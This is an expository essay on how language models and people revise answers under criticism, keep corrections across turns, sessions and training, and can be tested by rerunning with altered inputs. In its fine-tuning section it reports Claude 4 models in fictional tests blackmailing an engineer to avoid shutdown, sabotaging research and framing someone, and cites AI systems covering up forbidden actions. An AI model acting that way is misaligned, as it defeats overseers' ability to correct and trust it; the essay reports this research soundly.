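Models can hold to an answer too firmly and still give too much weight to criticism of it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied both tendencies, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked it 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. After each answer, they presented a fictitious adviser, described as another model that was right between 50% and 100% of the time. The adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer or only a placeholder.

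When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85% of its answers if it couldn't see them, but only 39% if it could. Seeing its answer also made it more confident in that answer, even when the adviser said nothing. In a much easier task, where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 75% of the replaced answers and 9% of its own, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown.

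Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with what probability theory recommends. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, a change that large would bring its confidence down to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, and so was no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually abandoned answers in which it had been less than 77% confident.

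GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. All of these models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because the advice came from another model rather than the user, so the overreaction can't be only a tendency to please the user. People, by contrast, tend to give advice too little weight, although that finding comes from separate studies with different measures. The hidden-answer test can't be run on people because they can't be made to forget their first answer.

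### The same argument from a user

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether it matters how an argument reaches the model. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where two models disagreed. One model's reasoning then became the objection to the other's answer. In some trials the objection came from the user as a reply. In others, the model saw both answers side by side, with no user objecting, and chose the more accurate one. The model's first answer was right in about half the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the objection argued for the right answer. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

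| How the model met the objection | Switched when first answer was wrong | Switched when first answer was right | Revision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" and names an answer | 65% | 43% | 22 |
| User says what the answer "should be" | 93% | 76% | 17 |

All but one of the models switched more often when the argument came as a user's reply. The increase appeared in both columns, so the score fell by only 4 points. Presenting the argument this way mainly made the models more willing to switch, and only slightly worse at telling when they should.

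Wording had a much larger effect than reasons did. When a neutrally worded message asked the models to weigh an answer with no supporting argument against their earlier analysis, they adopted it 24% of the time. When the user said that this "should be" the answer, they adopted it 85% of the time, more often than when the user supplied a full argument. A model might reasonably take such a sentence as an instruction about what to write. But if a supervisor says "that should be $1,200" and gets a revised report, she has learned very little about whether she was right.

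Models also differ in which kinds of objection change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven commercial models and compared each with an identical exchange that left out the user's objection. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often with a fairly confident opposing opinion than without it, while a mild challenge that offered no opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect, 22 points against 13. Both had little effect on Claude Opus 5. Across models, susceptibility to one kind was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. A single published "sycophancy rate" may therefore poorly predict how a model will respond to a particular supervisor's way of disagreeing.

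### Bad arguments and unanimous peers

Models give up correct answers even when the user expresses no disapproval. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had models write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. The message said only that this reasoning supported another choice. The most stable of seven models, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the same models may give way less often when they can work through the argument. The participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiments resisted wrong arguments far better, but they faced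 different problems and arguments.

Models also follow a crowd, much as Asch's participants did. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small open-weight models answered a question, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. The models gave up 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

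The comparison isn't quite even, because the peers in the "split" group already favoured the right answer. Three of the six gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one, which left less room for correct peers to improve the results. But the raw rates are bad even without that comparison. Subtracting 62.9 from 51.5 gives a revision score of about −11, so these models would have done better to follow their peers every time or to ignore them. One reason is that the peers gave answers without explanations, which may be enough to cast doubt on a right answer but not enough to help with a question the model couldn't solve. The questions it got wrong at first were also probably harder.

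The peers' credentials matter too. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine people or nine other models had all given the same answer. On a reading test, the models followed a wrong answer 37% of the time when told it came from human experts and 16% when told it came from other language models. Friends had about as much influence as other models. Deferring to the experts is somewhat sensible, since experts usually know more and nothing in the prompt suggested that these ones were unreliable. But it also means that a false claim to expertise can sway a model without any argument.

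### Flattery or gullibility

Sycophancy is usually attributed to training on human ratings, because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If a model agrees in order to win the user's approval, it should agree less when the user won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two Claude and two GPT models. They told each model that its score depended only on factual correctness, and that either the user would see its answer or only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief influenced the answers about equally in both conditions. When the user and a source described as trustworthy supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

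They conclude that sycophancy is largely a case of a more general tendency to revise answers in response to whatever is in the context window, and that models give the user's unsupported word more weight than it deserves. Who makes the claim does seem to matter, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

This makes sycophancy harder to fix, because a model needs the same tendency in order to accept a correction. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer when half the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Since half of those suggestions were correct, Opus accepted at most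 54% of the correct ones, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Sonnet's revision score was therefore within 4 points of zero. Opus's score can't be determined from these averages, so Opus may have been good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, or it may just have rejected most suggestions of both kinds.

Training a model against sycophancy can also make it less responsive to good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with two kinds of message. One applied pressure by saying only that the user believed a different, wrong answer, and the other supplied a reference note with relevant evidence. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B corrected 54% of its wrong answers after seeing the note and gave up 17% of its right answers under pressure. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 61% but gave up 71%.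 The researchers then trained Llama to resist pressure on a fact-checking task. The share of right answers it gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing evidence fell by 54. Training it both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence worked better, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and task the two did not both improve.

Ma and colleagues also found that the evidence corrected fewer errors when the user presented it as a personal opinion ("I think...") than when it came as a reference note. If a model changed its answers only to agree with the user, the personal opinion should have corrected more errors.

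### When the model can check

Some models do much better when they can work out the answer for themselves. Huang and Zhang asked six models to track two counters through many rounds of a simple program and say whether one had passed a threshold. The user then disagreed without offering any argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 when the user mildly questioned the answer. It did this by redoing the calculation. Fresh numerical working appeared in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under most of the objections.

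Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it dropped right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Counting only how often each model changed its answer would hide this difference.

An objection can therefore be useful even without reasons, if it prompts the worker to check. This may also explain why instructions to stand firm are disappointing. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, compared six ways of making models less likely to follow a crowd, and found that each made models more resistant to wrong peers but also less open to right ones. Models conformed most when they had no independent way to check their answers. Hussain and Nielbo recommend giving models such a check instead of another instruction to stand firm.

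In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tried something similar with five of Google's Gemini models. Before reading the user's reply, the agent writes down its main claims, what it has done to check them and how confident it is in each. If the agent was confident and the reply is vague, the agent keeps its work and asks for details. If the reply is specific, the agent investigates. Bui took the idea from advice to human decision-makers, who also find it hard to remember how good their evidence looked once they know something has gone wrong.

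In one test, the agents had finished twenty reports and calculations. Fifteen were correct and received mistaken criticism, and five were flawed and received a valid correction. Pooling the five models gives these results:

| Method | Flawed drafts fixed | Correct drafts spoiled | Revision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 96% | 55% | 41 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 96% | 45% | 51 |
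| Record written before reading the criticism | 92% | 12% | 80 |

Writing the same record after the criticism helped much less, because by then the agents tended to agree with the critic in what they wrote. In a larger test with difficult academic questions, where half the user's hints were valid and half were mistaken, the method raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's revision score from 43 to 58. Prompts telling the models to be stubborn reduced bad reversals only by making the models reject more valid hints.

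The size of the improvement on reports is probably due partly to how Bui set up the test. The mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection that named no specific fault, which is what the method teaches the agent to question. A mistaken supervisor who cited details, such as an invoice number and a date, would be harder to resist. The strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, also had little to gain. It spoiled none of its fifteen correct drafts without the record and one with it, although it still reversed some correct judgments in other tests.

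### People and models facing the same replies

So far, the evidence on people and the evidence on models have come from separate experiments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares how people and models respond to the same arguments. The arguments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts. The replies in each pair answered the same post, but one earned a delta without further discussion and the other didn't.

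Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, judged each reply separately under two sets of instructions. In the first, the model took the role of the person who had written the post and said whether the reply had changed its view. A "yes" meant that the original claim no longer fully represented what it believed. In the second, the model took the role of an impartial observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. In both cases it answered yes or no and gave a justification. The models were not asked for their own views on the topic.

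When the models played the poster, their answers agreed only slightly with the posters' own. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half the replies had earned a delta, kappa here equals the model's rate of saying yes to the successful replies minus its rate for the unsuccessful ones, a difference of about 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5. It therefore works like a revision score, except that its standard is whatever persuaded the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said yes to 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 said yes to 38% and 27%.

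When told to act as an observer instead of the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered yes to just 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the others, although the posts and replies were the same. All eight models were more resistant as observers than as posters. How readily a model changes "its" view in this test seems to depend heavily on the role the prompt gives it.

People and models also responded to somewhat different features. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models, which suggests that people valued a new angle and models responded better to replies that stayed close to the topic. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models, but they made up only about 1% of replies.

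The comparison is direct in that the replies and the outcome were the same, but the posters were defending views they held, while the models were playing a role. An argument can also be good without earning a delta. Some posters may have changed their minds later in the discussion, which the data would not count. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask other people to play the poster or predict the outcome, and those people might have done nearly as poorly as the models. Their result is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for people in studies of persuasion, but it doesn't show whether people or models respond better to good arguments.

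### More open, or more compliant?

On present evidence, models are more compliant than people, but nobody has shown that they are more open to reasons. They readily accept sound objections, but many accept mistaken ones nearly as readily, and a confident assertion can move them more than an argument does. People give too little weight to other people's opinions when those come without reasons. But when people hear an argument, at least on problems with a demonstrable answer, they seem to tell good arguments from bad ones better than most of the models in these studies. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and current models the same sound and mistaken objections and compare their revision scores.

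The average also doesn't show how much results differ between models and between tasks. Sonnet 4.6's scores of 51 and 65 on the counter problems would be respectable for a person, and it got them by checking the answer. So a supervisor who thinks the firm paid the $1,800 invoice in two parts should ask the model to search the ledger for partial payments, because then its revised answer will depend on what it finds and not on how sure she sounded. It would be riskier to argue with it about whether a supplier's short delivery matters, because there is no calculation to redo and the model may agree with whatever she says.

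## Whether a correction lasts

Suppose the model has searched the ledger, found the payments of $1,200 and $600, and agreed that the firm has paid the $1,800 invoice. The supervisor also wants it to get the next draft of the report right, and to recognise split payments at the thirtieth invoice and again next month. Ideally, the models her colleagues use would stop making the mistake too.

During the conversation, her correction exists only as text in the context window. Someone has to save it to a file for it to last longer. If it is to reach other people's conversations, it has to go into the model's weights, which usually only the developer can change. The analyst still remembers the correction after their conversation ends, though he may gradually forget it.

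### The next draft

A correction should be easiest to apply immediately, while it is the latest thing in the context window. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models apply nearly perfect feedback. A "solver" model attempted a problem. If its answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the right answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and the nine tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia.

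Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback. The best solvers ended 3 to 8 points short of that score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where the gap is roughly five to seven of the thirty problems. Detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's AIME score to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong.

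The models' behaviour on multiple-choice questions is harder to excuse. With four options, three different wrong guesses reveal the answer by elimination, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two.

When Jiang and colleagues had another model sort the Claude models' remaining errors, it attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. They looked for a cause and found that models that were more confident in their first answers were no harder to correct. The same was true of models answering questions about famous subjects, which had probably appeared often in their training data. Problems that needed more steps of reasoning caused little extra trouble, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the answers more random barely helped. Discarding answers that the model had already tried helped more, but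 didn't fully solve the problem.

Jiang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, but a model that understood the feedback and couldn't carry it out would produce much the same results. In one task, the solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers as if they were in base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds, which looks more like inability than resistance. The difference matters to a supervisor because explaining the error again won't help a worker who can't do the calculation.

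These solvers are all out of date, and newer models seem to do well when someone points out a specific fault in ordinary work. The Gemini agents in Bui's test fixed nearly all their flawed drafts after a valid correction. But those drafts were reports and calculations, which are easier to repair than competition mathematics.

People don't always improve after feedback either. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 measurements of feedback's effect on people's performance. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But in about 38% of cases, it lowered performance. Chance probably explains some of those cases, since the measurements averaged only about 39 observations each. If feedback always helped by 0.41 standard deviations,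 though, only about one in ten measurements with 39 observations would come out negative by chance, so feedback probably did lower performance in many of the other cases.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the person. If the supervisor tells the analyst that he is careless, rather than that he missed a shortfall of 20 cartons, he may think about his reputation instead of the cartons.

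The two sets of results don't show whether people or models make better use of feedback, because many of the people received only a score, while the solvers got a detailed explanation. Jiang and colleagues' experiment also couldn't have detected any harm from feedback, because a model that got a question right never had to answer it again. Feedback can harm models' work too. Tumpati and colleagues' smaller models became worse at spotting contradictions after feedback on their balance sheets.

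### The rest of the conversation

The supervisor's explanation of split payments stays in the context window word for word, at least until the software summarises the conversation to save space. But a model can stop acting on an instruction that is still in its context. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes remembering a constraint from still following it, and points out that tests of whether a model can find a fact in a long text measure only whether it remembers. At the thirtieth invoice, the model might be able to repeat the rule about split payments and still report two part-payments as a missing payment.

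*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) measured how well models keep following instructions over simulated conversations of fifty turns. It used 1,446 instructions about form and style from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and left out any that models tend to follow without being asked, so a model couldn't score well just by behaving normally. Another model checked every reply. It sometimes wrongly marked replies as breaking the instruction, but it would have done so early and late alike, so this probably doesn't explain a decline in how often models followed instructions.

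The eleven models' average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the user gave one instruction at the start, and by 38% when the user gave three. Some of the extra loss comes from the scoring, because a reply counted as a success only if it followed every instruction in force. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time and its failures are unrelated, it will follow all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If its rate for each instruction drops to 70%, its rate for all three drops to 0.7³ = 34%. A 20-point loss on each instruction becomes a 39-point loss on all three, even if the instructions don't interfere with one another.

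Accuracy fell most, by 63%, when the user added the second and third instructions later. Part of this drop reflects the number of instructions, since the models began with one and ended with three. But once all three were in force, the models also did worse than when they received all three at the start. A supervisor would therefore do better to give all her standing instructions at the beginning, but she tends to make corrections one at a time, as she finds the errors.

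When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then usually fell faster than the first time. This suggests she could restore a fading correction by stating it again, although Canaverde and colleagues tested new instructions, not repeated ones.

The best of the eleven models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single instruction but 40% when instructions accumulated. It is a small, fast model, so the strongest models of late 2026 may retain instructions better. Some evidence suggests that fading affects coding agents too. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), he found that the agent became less likely to follow an instruction as it wrote more functions (self-contained pieces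 of a program) in a session, though he described the result as exploratory.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives three reasons why an earlier instruction loses its influence. Other text piles up around it, the model's own earlier mistakes affect later replies, and standing instructions count for less as the conversation goes on. In one example, a user asks for every response to be under 200 words, and the model complies in its first reply but exceeds the limit in its second and third. The paper's remedy is to pick out such instructions and keep them in a separate block at the front of the text. Shortening the conversation isn't enough by itself, because something still has to decide which instructions to keep.

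People also stop acting on instructions they remember. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour, although they knew what to look for. No one seems to have tested people on Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, so it isn't clear whether people's or models' attention to instructions fades faster. A tired analyst can recover by taking a break. The nearest equivalent for a model is a new conversation, but the supervisor then has to make sure it includes the correction.

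### The next session

Most of what researchers know about saved corrections comes from programming. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers learn a project's customs when colleagues review their work. Agents often start a task without that history, so projects write their customs down in files with names like AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code finds these files automatically and keeps a separate folder of notes for each project. Some other agents load the main file at the start and a subfolder's file only when they read something else in that subfolder.

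An agent may load a file and still not follow its instructions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched 621 versions of such files with 6,541 changes that agents had made to real software. They wrote small programs to check whether each change followed the instructions that applied to it. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. Agents may have followed some of the first group even without the files, so the overall rate could overstate the files' effect.

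An experiment by Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, avoids that problem by using a rule that no agent would follow by chance. They added one line to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, requiring the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and ran each task three times with each wording. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent marked every function:

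| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment..." | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify..." | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify... without..." | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A single missing comment fails the whole session, so an agent can add the comment nearly every time and still fail many sessions. But the two open-weight models hardly followed the rule at all. This may be partly because they ran in different software from the Claude models.

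Tsuchida and colleagues also tried adding a reason, that an auditing system used the comment to find the agent's work. Adding it made no difference to Opus, helped gpt-oss-120b and made Sonnet much worse. The conditional wording did worse than both direct wordings for all three models on which wording had a clear effect, perhaps because the agent first has to notice that the condition applies. The supervisor would naturally save her correction as a conditional, such as "If an invoice looks unpaid, check for part-payments." On this evidence she might do better with "For every invoice, search for payments that add up to the total." Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type and one rather arbitrary rule, so she should test the wording on her own invoices.

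Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study of software projects whose rules required agents to refuse to contribute. All four models tested broke these rules every time, even when the prompt included the exact rule. A saved note seems especially ineffective when it conflicts with what someone has just asked the agent to do.

A note is weaker still if the agent has to look for it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment in which agents that received no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. A supervisor who saves her correction in a folder of accounting policies, rather than in the file that the software loads at the start, shouldn't expect the agent to find it.

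Agents can also follow a saved correction for too long. Xu and Wu (2026) studied outdated instruction files in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed the outdated file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. If the firm raises its tolerance from one cent to one dollar and nobody updates the file, the agent may keep rejecting invoices for discrepancies of a few cents, whereas an analyst might hear about the change in conversation.

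Researchers disagree about whether instruction files improve the work overall. Voria and colleagues cite a study in which files written by developers slightly raised agents' success rate, while files written by language models slightly lowered it, and costs rose by about 20%. Another study they cite found that agents with an instruction file finished about 29% faster. Since the files written by models did worse than those written by developers, there is reason to read the notes an agent writes for itself before relying on them.

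McMillan notes that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a supervisor may not notice a lapse. Turning the rule into a check that runs outside the model can help. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a system that does this for coding rules, achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. For split payments, a short program could search the ledger for combinations of payments that add up to each supposedly unpaid invoice, and send the report back if it finds one. The correction would then no longer depend on the model's memory.

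People can remember a correction without loading a file, but they forget what they don't use. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled studies that tested people on a skill after a period without practice. Right after training, the loss was very small. After more than a year, it was 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of their training. The loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones, and for tasks requiring accuracy than for those requiring speed. An analyst who reconciles invoices every month gets regular practice and may need no reminder after the second or third time. A note saved for a model doesn't fade after a year without use, but following it repeatedly doesn't make the model more likely to follow it the next time.

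### Every later copy of the model

Fine-tuning puts a correction into the weights, so every copy of the new version has it, and nobody needs to save a note or leave room for one in the context window. But it is difficult to get the model to learn the right lesson. A model trained on hundreds of invoices paid in two parts might learn to look for two payments and still miss a third one.

Anthropic faced a more serious form of this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

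They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with instructions telling the assistant to consider its values openly, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in these examples too, but more often explained why. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

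A third set of examples worked as well with far less data, although it looked much less like the test. In these examples, the assistant advised a user who had an ethical problem, such as how to settle a copyright dispute. The assistant faced no temptation itself and used no tools. This set had 3 million tokens, while the largest set of test-like examples had 85 million. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

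The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, not much lower than with no correction.

In another experiment, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Since developers rarely stop after one correction, they also checked whether later training would undo the benefit. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through another round of reinforcement learning.

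Training on cases like the test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training cases. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the correction had worked. The same problem arises with an analyst who has memorised the answer to last year's audit question.

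Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a gloomier assessment. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His examples of recent unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems include cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

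The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey describes how corrective training usually turns out, and Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt also generalized poorly. Thousands of demonstrations of good conduct barely changed the model's behaviour on very similar tests. They then found methods that carry over better, but measured them on a limited set of situations and mainly on older models. They don't fully understand why the methods work, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss. Explaining the reasons seems to improve the chance that a correction will carry over to new situations, but a developer still has to check each time.

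Reasons helped much more reliably here than in Tsuchida and colleagues' instruction files, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Tsuchida and colleagues added a single clause about an auditing system to a file, while this experiment trained a model on thousands of worked-out ethical arguments. A supervisor who adds "because payments may be split" to her note is also just adding a clause, so she can't expect the results of that training.

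A supervisor usually can't fine-tune the model herself, because developers control the weights of their commercial models. Some developers offer customers a fine-tuning service, and anyone with suitable hardware and skills can fine-tune an open-weight model. But correcting one fault may create another. Ma and colleagues' training against sycophancy, for example, made a model less responsive to evidence. For most supervisors, the practical way to correct every copy is to report the fault and hope the developer fixes it.

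An employer can't correct all its analysts at once either. It has to write a procedure or run a course, and people may not apply what they learn. Saks and Belcourt (2006), in *An Investigation of Training Activities and Transfer of Training in Organizations*, asked training professionals what percentage of employees used their training on the job. The average estimates were 62% immediately after training, 44% after six months and 34% after a year. These estimates are impressions and cover all kinds of training, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for models.

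A new version of the model may respond differently to the supervisor's saved notes. In Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, the rule beginning with "Never" worked in 71% of sessions with Claude Opus 5 and 17% with Claude Sonnet 5, although both models came from the same developer and ran in the same software. When her firm changes models, she should test the new one on an invoice with a split payment before she trusts it with the folder.

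## Testing a worker by rerunning, altering and looking inside it

The supervisor can try a new model on an invoice with a split payment in a minute. She can run the same invoice a thousand times, then change the supplier's name and run it a thousand times more. If she saves no notes between runs, no trial affects the next, because each starts with the same weights and the same text. She can't do this with the analyst. She has reason to doubt both workers' explanations of their decisions, but she can often find out by experiment why the model decided as it did. This is probably the best argument that models are easier to deal with than people.

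### Changing only the name

Suppose the firm also has the model decide which customers may buy on credit, and the supervisor worries that it treats some applicants differently because of their names. She takes 500 real applications and makes two copies of each. One copy gets a name from a first list, the other gets a name from a second list, and everything else is identical. The model sees each copy in a separate conversation. These are invented results:

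| | Approved with second name | Refused with second name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with first name | 310 | 35 |
| Refused with first name | 15 | 140 |

The model approved 345 of the 500 applications with the first name (69%) and 325 with the second (65%). In 450 pairs both copies got the same decision, so the whole difference comes from the other 50:

difference = (35 − 15) ÷ 500 = 4 percentage points

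95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 2.7 percentage points

The true difference is therefore probably between 1.3 and 6.7 points. If she had used 1,000 different applications, 500 with each kind of name, the margin would have been about 5.8 points, and a 4-point difference could easily have been chance. Pairing the applications more than halves the margin because the applicants' finances are the same in each pair.

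Some of the 50 pairs would have received different decisions even without a change of name, because a model can answer identical text in two ways. That noise should favour each list about equally, so it doesn't easily explain a split of 35 to 15. To check a single case, she can rerun one of these pairs many times. If the model approves the application in 900 of 1,000 runs with one name and 600 of 1,000 with the other, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6, and she knows that the name matters for that particular applicant. She still doesn't know why it matters. The name might suggest the applicant's sex, age, class or nationality, and she would need to test several names of each kind to tell these apart.

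A human credit manager given the same application twice would recognise it and probably repeat his first decision to be consistent. His supervisor could disguise the second copy and wait six months, but the disguise would change other details, and the manager would have changed too, with no way to return him to his earlier state. She could give the second copy to a colleague instead, but one of the two may be stricter. With hundreds of managers, such differences average out, but then she learns about managers in general and very little about him.

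### Hiring managers and a hospital algorithm

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, drew this contrast from two studies he helped write. For the first, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which had a distinctively black name. They spent months collecting advertisements every day, faxing résumés and waiting for employers to call the voice mail numbers they had set up, before they had anything to analyse. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. But an average over many employers didn't show that any one firm was at fault. Mullainathan also knew of no easy remedy, since implicit bias training seems to have a modest effect at best.

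The second study examined an algorithm that helped to allocate health care and had affected roughly a hundred million people in the United States. The researchers in effect tested what it would do with a given patient, hundreds of thousands of times. It rated black patients as lower risk than white patients who were about as sick, because its designers had used health care spending as a measure of sickness, and American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would remove it. Many health systems also accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

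Swapping names would not have revealed this bias. The algorithm didn't use patients' race, so changing it in the records would have left every score the same. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with how sick the patients were. A model that marks down credit applicants from certain districts could also pass the supervisor's test of 500 pairs. To catch it, she would need to know which customers eventually paid.

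*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan et al., 2019) bases a legal argument on the same contrast. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about his reasons or may not know them. An algorithm is opaque in a different way, because nobody can in general work out what it will do by reading its code. But a court can have the program run again with some feature of a candidate changed, and see how the decision changes.

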